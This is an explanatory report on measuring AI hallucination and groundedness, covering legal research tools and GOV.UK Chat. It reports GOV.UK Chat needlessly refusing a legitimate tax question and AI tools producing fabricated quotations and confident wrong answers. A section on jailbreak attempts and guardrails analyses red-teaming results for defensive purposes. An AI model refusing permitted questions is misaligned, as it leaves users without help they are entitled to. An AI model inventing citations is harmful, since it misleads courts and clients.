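The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the study had still disputed the "nearly zero" claim, which was about the Westlaw product. The complaint was fair, because Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by Thomson Reuters's in-house lawyers and not the general body of cases and statutes, so it was bound to leave many questions unanswered. LexisNexis took advantage of the mismatch in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

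Thomson Reuters bears some responsibility for the omission. In the June 2024 preprint, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) disclose that the company refused three requests for access and agreed only after the first results came out. The fairer comparison, with the Westlaw product, narrowed Lexis+ AI's lead, leaving it about one and a half times as accurate. But Thomson Reuters did worse on hallucination, as the Westlaw product's rate was nearly double that of Ask Practical Law AI.

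A second objection is that the vendors reported far lower hallucination rates. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because a company that counts only invented cases will find fewer hallucinations than one that also counts misused cases. Some may also come from the questions, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and say their figures do not estimate how often lawyers' queries go wrong in general. A vendor that sampled everyday queries might well find a lower rate, but it would have to publish the questions and the grading before anyone could rely on that figure.

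The tools tested are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Lexis+ AI's responses were changing even during the testing. The 2024 percentages are therefore not a sound basis for choosing or rejecting a current product. The study's definitions have lasted better, and later testers have also scored answers and sources separately.

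### Tests from 2025 and 2026

For *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, tested three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

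ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher on sources. When asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly named two states with laws in force. However, it cited an article instead of the statutes, so a lawyer would still have had to find the law.

The 80% is the share of available points earned, not the share of answers that were right. Graders gave each answer up to three points, so a tool that reached the right conclusion with minor errors in every answer would score 67%. The lawyers scored lower overall partly because their answers were shorter and lost points for missing elements, but they had fewer zero scores than the AI products.

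Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test and then did not want its results made public. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to have them published, and Vals AI discloses that one or more of those companies are its customers.

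Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the market leaders on a narrower task. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule on unemployment insurance. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw's survey tool 58%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules that existed. Westlaw found 91% but was wrong about half of the rules it reported, so a lawyer using it would have spent hours ruling out provisions that did not apply.

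The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. They then found that the reference answers, which government lawyers had compiled over months, missed some real provisions, and correcting them raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare. Even that comparison slightly favours STARA, because Westlaw accepts only 300 characters per query and the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. Daniel Ho of Stanford co-wrote both this study and the 2024 test, so the two are not fully independent. The results are good evidence against relying on these survey features for unemployment law, but we can infer little from them about ordinary research questions.

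Newer general-purpose models do not always hallucinate citations less often than older ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 had a higher rate of hallucinated citations than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

### Invented sources and misused ones

*Commit or Abstain?* reports that a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court has reached 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The best-known examples involve cases that do not exist. Earlier in 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* over more than 24 fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* (2026). Looking up a fake case exposes the problem, but a real case that does not support the point takes longer to detect. A public defender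 interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite such cases.

The same court, the Sixth Circuit, dealt with misused sources in *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris pleaded guilty, then appealed the two-level increase the trial judge had applied under the federal sentencing guidelines for his leadership role in drug trafficking. A member of his lawyer's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer, Steven Howe, worked on the draft for six hours and filed it without properly checking the authorities. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

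In the passages that worried the judges, the brief cited real authorities but attributed fake quotations to them. One was attributed to the guidelines' official commentary and the others to two earlier decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges could not find any of the three in the cited sources or anywhere else. The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a leadership increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did vacate an increase, but over a counting method unrelated to Farris's appeal, and the defendant in that case had conceded that he was a supervisor.

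Howe accepted that AI had produced the false quotations and took responsibility for not catching them. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline, while his client had to wait for new briefs. The judges cited the study by Magesh and colleagues and warned that lawyers must understand the risks of AI tools even when a trusted legal provider sells them. The case shows that CoCounsel, a newer product than those in the 2024 test, could still make the same kind of mistake, though one case is not enough to estimate its error rate.

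A report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government contained invented and misused sources. It reviewed the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for people on welfare payments. In August 2025 a journalist sent the government a list of errors, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released with its correspondence. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article by Carolyn Adams that also appears to be invented.

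The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte used it to justify a point about modular system design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Checking a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books and the wrong title, but noticing the misuse required reading the article.

Deloitte (2025) told the finance department in a letter that its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations from a source list. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The government had approved AI for a different task, analysing computer code. An evaluation limited to code analysis would have missed these errors, which came from a formatting job that probably seemed too minor to test.

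The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). In its apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The firm stood by the report's findings, which may be sound, but readers of the original version could not use those citations to check them.

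### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The Stanford graders gave each answer a single label, so one false sentence in 20 had the same effect as 20 false sentences. IMDA's method is finer because it splits an answer into claims, and it also works for citations if the tester checks each claim against its source. The table does this for an invented answer about the sentencing rule in *Farris*, assuming the search has retrieved the guideline and both earlier decisions.

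| Claim | Citation | Does the citation support the claim? | Does any retrieved document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Section 3B1.1(c) adds two levels for a leadership role | Section 3B1.1(c) | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The Sixth Circuit reversed such an increase in *Washington* | *Washington* | No, the court upheld it | No |
| 3. The Sixth Circuit vacated an increase in *Anthony* | *Anthony* | Yes | Yes |
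| 4. The reason was the lower court's method of counting | *Anthony* | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded a supervisory role | None | No citation to check | Yes, *Anthony* |

Three numbers follow from the table:

share of claims supported = claims that a retrieved document supports / all claims = 4/5 = 80%

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 3/4 = 75%

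citation recall = claims that their own citation supports / all claims = 3/5 = 60%

The share of claims that are supported measures groundedness in the computer-science sense. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of its claims that its citations support. Precision alone is easy to inflate, because an answer that made five claims and correctly cited a source for only the first would have 100% precision and 20% recall.

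All three scores depend on how the tester divides the text into claims. If the tester treats claims 3 and 4 as one, the same answer scores 75%, 67% and 50%. Two systems are comparable only if the tester splits their answers by the same rule. The scores also give every claim equal weight, although the second claim is the one that could lose an appeal. Under the Stanford definitions, that claim alone makes the whole answer hallucinated. This whole-answer measure is better for a lawyer who wants to know whether an answer is safe to use as it stands, while an engineer can use the claim-level scores to find what to repair.

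To check a claim, the tester first confirms that the source exists and contains any words quoted from it. Software can do both, and a text search would have exposed all three quotations in *Farris*. The tester then decides whether the source applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists the legal factors to consider, including the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. Without this step, a claim taken faithfully from *Arturo D.* would count as supported even though a later court had overturned that decision. Finally, the tester reads the source and judges whether it supports the claim.

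Automation is weakest at the later steps. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for citation errors that researchers had inserted into legal briefs. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would miss about one error in six. Such a checker is useful as an extra pass before filing, but it cannot replace reading the cases.

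### What a groundedness benchmark leaves out

A firm that lacks the resources to do this work for every model can start with a public benchmark. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which gives a model a document and a request and requires a long answer based only on that document. A review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports that the original version had 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Judge models first checked whether an answer addressed the request, then whether the document supported it. The first check stops a model from scoring well with short, safe answers that are unhelpful.

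*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a second version of the grounding test, with improved judge models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0% but came first on the overall leaderboard, which also tests memory, web search and questions about images. A firm that chose between the two by overall score would have picked the one that was worse at keeping to a document. These scores date from December 2025 and newer models have since come out, so a buyer should look up current scores.

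FACTS Grounding supplies the document, so it does not test whether a firm's search would have found the right one. Poor search contributed to almost half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations in 2024, and such a benchmark would have missed that cause. FACTS Grounding also treats the supplied document as the authority, so the airline assistant that repeated an outdated refund page would pass. The benchmark leaves out tasks that need complex reasoning, so it does not test whether a model would combine a firm's general policy with the three amendments that modify it.

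To learn how a model handles its documents, a firm has to run its own questions through its own search and score each claim in the answers. It also needs a completeness score, because an answer that omits a condition loses no points under any of the three formulas.

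## GOV.UK Chat: accuracy, completeness and resistance to misuse before and after release

The British government made completeness one of its six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, a RAG chatbot that answers the public's questions from guidance on the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built a first prototype in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GDS published results during development, and outsiders have since tested the live version.

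In the first trial, GDS invited 1,000 people to try a prototype that ran on an OpenAI model, and 157 answered a survey. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% found the responses useful, but expert reviewers judged them less accurate than a site like GOV.UK needs. The prototype also made up some information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

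GDS then changed most of the system. The prototype had used whole web pages, some of them too long for the model, so GDS split the pages into sections that kept their headings. It also switched to Anthropic's Claude models. In November 2024, GDS began a pilot for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. Its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists new filters and more complete answers among the improvements.

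The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which GDS is part of, published a technical record of the version that app users tested in October 2025. Software first rejected any question that contained something like an email address or a card number. A language model sorted the remaining questions into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK could answer. For questions of this last type, the system searched about 700,000 sections from roughly 100,000 pages, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an answer from the best matches, with links. Another model call checked the answer before the user saw it.

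### Six criteria and three kinds of evaluation

GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out the six criteria. The last column of this table gives an invented example of how Chat could fail each one when a landlord asks how the government taxes rent.

| Criterion | What GDS looks for | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | It states a true rule that none of the retrieved pages contains |
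| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions properly | It explains tenants' rights, or gives no answer |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It says the first £2,000 of rent is tax-free, when the figure is £1,000 |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | It leaves out that a landlord who takes the £1,000 allowance cannot also deduct expenses |
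| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It says £1,000 today and £2,000 tomorrow |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It suggests a way to hide the rent from the tax authority |

The live chatbot has made the completeness error in the table. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly gave the allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but did not mention that landlords can deduct their actual expenses instead of claiming the allowance. A landlord with £4,000 of rent and £3,000 of deductible expenses who knew only about the allowance would pay tax on £3,000, rather than the £1,000 left after deducting expenses.

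GDS wanted each new version to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. This is stricter than CLEAR's weighted score, in which a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another.

It evaluates the chatbot in three ways. Automated tests compare its output with stored examples, such as questions paired with an ideal answer. A judge model scores factual precision (how much of the answer is right), factual recall (how much of the ideal answer it contains), relevance and groundedness. Each test targets one component, according to *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the documentation for GDS's testing tool. The Singapore pilot's main report recommends this approach. Some of the judge models are Amazon's, so they may be less likely to share Claude's blind spots.

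In manual evaluation, subject experts and content designers read conversations and score the answers. In the web pilot they scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. Specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, also scored answers before the business pilot, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. The third method, automated live monitoring, flags possible problems in real conversations for a person to review.

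The automated tests can run after every change, but they cover only questions that somebody has already written down. Live monitoring covers whatever the public asks, but it has no ideal answer to compare with the chatbot's, so it may miss a plausible answer that omits a condition. Experts can notice such omissions, but they have time to read only a sample of the answers.

### What the 90% covers

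GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots. On the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% "across all topics". The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions and took an average of 10.7 seconds per answer.

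GDS's assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed this strict test had dealt with only part of the question, so the 90% accuracy figure combines correctness and completeness. Readers cannot tell from it how many of the failures were false statements and how many were omissions. GDS published no separate scores for groundedness, completeness or the consistency of repeated answers.

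GDS also doesn't say how the 90% treats the 12% of in-scope questions that got no answer. If it had counted them as failures, accuracy could not have exceeded 88%. Assuming both percentages describe the same questions, GDS must either have left the unanswered questions out or counted them as successes. For 1,000 in-scope questions, the two possibilities give:

accurate answers if the 90% covers only answered questions = 1,000 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 792

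accurate answers if an unanswered question counts as a success = 900 − 120 = 780

On the first and more natural reading, only about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (78% on the other reading), 9% get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12% get none. The last two groups should be kept separate because a wrong answer may stop someone from looking elsewhere, which they would know to do if they got no answer.

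If the 90% figure is based on all 1,338 reviewed questions, its margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way, much smaller than the rise from 76%. GDS credits its data scientists and better models for the rise, but does not say whether it used the same questions for both figures, so easier questions may explain part of it.

GDS also says the chatbot is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it gives no figures for those assistants. The Open Data Institute's public benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, tests language models on such questions and could support a comparison.

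Users' opinions changed much less than accuracy did. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as for the 2023 prototype. The app survey appears to have had only 45 responses, so the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A larger survey could not replace expert grading, because a user who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule usually cannot tell when the answer leaves out an exception.

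### Two guardrails and 508 attempts

Jailbreaking means deliberately manipulating a language model into producing content that its operator prohibits. GDS disclosed in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that this had happened in internal testing and could happen again, but thought ordinary users were very unlikely to see harmful output.

The chatbot has two layers of guardrails, which are automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that the input check uses a language model to pass or fail a question based on whether it is a jailbreak attempt. The output check uses a model to test the finished answer against a list of rules on topics such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. This second check can stop a bad answer even if the input check missed the attack.

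GDS decided to add the output check in July 2024, after a red team (testers who try to make a system misbehave) exposed problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewording the model's instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) compares checking each rule in a separate model call with checking them all in one. Separate calls would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. The team chose a single call, which had done well in tests, but recognised that such a complex prompt might fail.

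The guardrails also make it harder to speed up the chatbot. Test users liked seeing the start of an answer before the model had finished the rest, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails to allow this.

Before the launch, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also red-teamed the chatbot. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and says its guardrails blocked all of them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister gave the House of Lords the same result for the October 2025 pilot alone.

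A run of 508 blocked attempts does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all 508 fail is (1 − p)^508. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^508 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/508 ≈ 0.6%

Under the *rule of three*, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this rule, GDS's result is compatible with guardrails that fail as often as once in 170 attempts.

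This bound applies only to attempts like those in the pilots. GDS recruited people to ask about government services, and few of them are likely to have been skilled attackers. An attacker can learn from a refusal, change the prompt and try again, then share whatever works. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed, so the calculation no longer holds. Even without learning, an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success if the true failure rate were 0.1%, which is well inside the bound.

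AISI's experience with other systems is another reason not to rely on the 0.6%. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safety rules generally, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Against determined attackers, the time or number of steps needed to break a system is more informative than the share of attempts that fail, which is why PRISM Eval counted steps at Changi Airport. According to DSIT's record, AISI and a separate security check found the chatbot resilient overall but could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

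GDS does not explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If it counted only the questions that its own input check flagged, the total would exclude every attack the check missed, and a perfect score would be inevitable. A human review of a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help settle this.

For now, a successful attack would do limited damage because the chatbot only answers questions. GDS is also experimenting with agents that carry out tasks for users, and a similar failure in one of these could have much more serious effects.

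### The cost of refusing legitimate questions

According to the 2024 design record, false positives, in which the output check rejects an acceptable answer, would make the chatbot less useful. After the launch, the chatbot repeatedly refused to answer when Ruby Flanagan of Which? asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. It replied that it could not give advice or answer. On her third attempt, she learned that the response had failed the chatbot's content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. The chatbot told her to rephrase the question, but refused the new version too.

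The government has good reason not to let a chatbot plan people's estates, but the chatbot could have explained GOV.UK's published rules on gifts and exemptions without recommending anything. GDS designed the sorting step partly to offer users a constructive way forward when the chatbot cannot do what they ask. The only way forward Flanagan describes is the instruction to rephrase, which didn't work.

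One person's test cannot show how often this happens, and the 12% figure does not separate needless refusals from questions where the published guidance lacked enough detail. GDS could find out by reviewing the in-scope questions that got no answer and counting how many had a usable answer on GOV.UK. GDS argues that giving no answer is better than giving misleading information. That is right for a question about a visa deadline that GOV.UK does not cover, but the argument is weaker when the answer is on the website and the user has to ring a helpline instead.

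### Wrong and incomplete answers about tax

The chatbot was cautious about inheritance tax but not about a similar question on giving away a house. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the live chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG reports in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that it asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot replied that none would be.

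This was wrong, because the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought the house for £200,000 and it is now worth £300,000, they may owe tax on the £100,000 gain, even though the sister pays nothing. Someone who trusted the chatbot could give the house away and then face a tax bill with no sale money to pay it.

The system may have treated the two questions differently because of their wording. "How do I reduce" sounds like a request for advice, while asking whether tax is due sounds like a question of fact. A filter that looks for advice cannot identify the answers most likely to be wrong. Identifying those would require some estimate of the system's confidence.

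LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, a government contribution to heating costs. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But repayment depends on total taxable income, and the threshold is £35,000. A pensioner who also received £3,000 in taxable rent would have an income of £36,000 and could have to repay it.

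The rest of the reply linked to the right guidance and suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about whether the answer was complete. LITRG was concerned that some people would read only the first line. The chatbot could have avoided the problem by starting with the condition, or by asking whether the user had any other income. GDS had already introduced clarifying questions for ambiguous requests, but this request was clearly worded and left out a fact that the user might not have known was relevant.

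The chatbot did better when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant having to file a tax return. It correctly gave the £10,000 threshold, explained that other circumstances could still require a return and described how the government collects the tax without one. LITRG considered this answer comprehensive.

The tax expert Dan Neidle reported similar problems to The Times. In one exchange, described in Bearing & Course Advisory's consultancy paper *AI is exposing the organisation* (2026), the chatbot was asked what would happen to a person's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. It replied that they would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. That conclusion may have been right, since the scheme excludes anyone who expects an adjusted net income (income after certain deductions) of more than £100,000, and the rise would take them to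 exactly that amount. But the reply did not mention the limit, and one more pound would end the entitlement. Neidle's examples also included incorrect guidance on capital gains tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

DSIT told National Technology News, in *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, that it disputed Neidle's description of the answers as misleading and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions. For the childcare question, this defence works only if the answer just has to be literally correct. By GDS's own completeness criterion, a parent whose income is about to reach the limit needs to know that the limit exists.

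Before the wider launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's published pilot results include no accuracy figure for helpline staff, so they cannot support the comparison. Bearing & Course Advisory points out that a person answering the same question might ask for more information or pass the case to a specialist.

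The government's other protection is a warning in *About GOV.UK Chat*, the official guidance page, which calls the tool experimental and tells users to double-check its answers. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, nevertheless promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". Which? explains that users who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC is bound by its own incorrect advice only in narrow circumstances, and the repeated warnings make it harder to argue that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake, even though the correct page was one click away. A British taxpayer in a similar position would probably bear the cost, so an answer that omits a condition is more serious than the word "incomplete" suggests.

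### How a 90% average can hide a weak topic

LITRG's results suggested accuracy on tax was below 90%, but LITRG gave no percentage and noted that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. It also chose its own questions, which may have been harder than the ones people usually ask. The test is good evidence that particular errors occur, but not of how common they are.

A lower score on tax would not contradict GDS's figure. Suppose that 20% of questions are about tax and the chatbot gets 70% of those right, while it gets 95% right on everything else. The overall accuracy is then

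0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 95% = 90%

A chatbot with a published accuracy of 90% could still answer 30% of tax questions inaccurately. These figures are invented, but such a gap would matter because tax is among the topics in greatest demand, according to GDS. Tax may also be harder than other topics for GOV.UK Chat. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot's sources do not include HMRC's manuals, so it may lack the detail needed for less common cases.

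GDS's app pilot was probably large enough to give a useful score for tax. If a fifth of the 1,338 reviewed questions were about tax, a score of 70% on those 268 or so questions would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A topic that made up 2% of the sample would have only about 27 questions and a margin of around 17 points. GDS would therefore need to collect extra questions on rare subjects where mistakes are serious.

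The accuracy figure the government gave at launch has the same limitation. The chatbot had been available in the app without publicity since 26 March 2026, and by mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the chatbot was performing as well as in the recent pilot, and National Technology News reports that its accuracy matched the 90% benchmark. GDS's announcement does not give the number of answers reviewed or a breakdown by topic.

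An overall figure can also change when the chatbot has not. In the example above, if tax grew from 20% to 40% of questions, overall accuracy would fall to 85%. Conversely, a new model could improve the answers about driving licences and worsen those about tax while the average stayed at 90%. GDS built the chatbot so that it could switch to newer models, and each switch is a reason to measure accuracy on each topic again.

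## Scoring that penalises wrong guesses: confidence, calibration and the option not to answer

GDS would rather its chatbot gave no answer than a misleading one, but most public benchmarks give zero for a wrong answer and zero for no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading is one reason language models keep giving made-up answers, and that benchmarks should instead deduct points for wrong answers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. A revised version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added experiments.

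### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, despite being told to respond only if it knew. A model that guessed on 1,000 questions of this kind would get about three right by luck and about 997 wrong. On a benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, it would still score higher than a model that replied "I don't know" every time.

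The same reasoning applies to any question. If the best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small p is.

Some of the errors originate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Unlike spelling, a birthday that appears only once in that text follows no pattern the model could learn. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes. Later training can teach a model to decline such questions, but developers often choose between training methods by comparing accuracy scores, in which declining counts as a failure.

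"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading instructions may rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
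|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

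The argument shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards. Companies such as OpenAI also choose their own training targets, so they do not have to wait for benchmark makers to change the rules.

### Stating a threshold and charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The expected score from answering is therefore

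p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by (1 − t) and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

At a target of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. At 75%, the expected score is zero. The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9.

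Exam boards have long used penalties like these, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the test instructions, which the Nature version calls an "open rubric". Without that information, a model has no basis for choosing between caution and a best guess. With it, testers can raise the penalty and check whether the model declines to answer more often and makes fewer errors. The proposal calls a model *behaviourally calibrated* if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

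In February 2026, the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have scored better by declining every question. Newer models have since replaced these four, but an airline still should not assume that its assistant will be right 75% of the time just because it has been instructed to answer only when 75% sure.

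### Calibration and discrimination are different properties

Many systems attach a number to each answer, which allows a more detailed test. To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), a tester sorts n answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / n) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

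The *Brier score* works answer by answer. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is the best possible value for both. *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

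AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than a coin toss.

Here are three invented versions of the refund assistant, each with 75 right answers out of 100:

| | Constant | Informative | Overconfident |
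|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 75% on every answer | 95% on 60 answers, 45% on 40 | 99% on 60 answers, 89% on 40 |
| Right answers | 75 of 100 | 57 of 60 and 18 of 40 | 57 of 60 and 18 of 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated and make 25 errors. Staff can't use the constant version's confidence to find any of them, but the informative version puts 22 in its low-confidence group, where staff can look for them.

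The overconfident version has the worst Brier score but is easy to repair. If the airline grades enough answers to learn that those labelled "99%" are right 95% of the time and those labelled "89%" are right 45% of the time, it can relabel them and get the informative version. Relabelling cannot help the constant version, because all its answers have the same label. A buyer who looks only at ECE would choose the constant version over the overconfident one, even though the overconfident one is more useful after relabelling.

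None of these scores replaces the error rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### When the assistant should answer

Suppose a right answer is worth V to the airline, a wrong one costs C, and passing the customer to a member of staff costs E. Answering is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, and passing the case on is worth −E. The assistant should answer when

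pV − (1 − p)C > −E, or p > (C − E)/(V + C)

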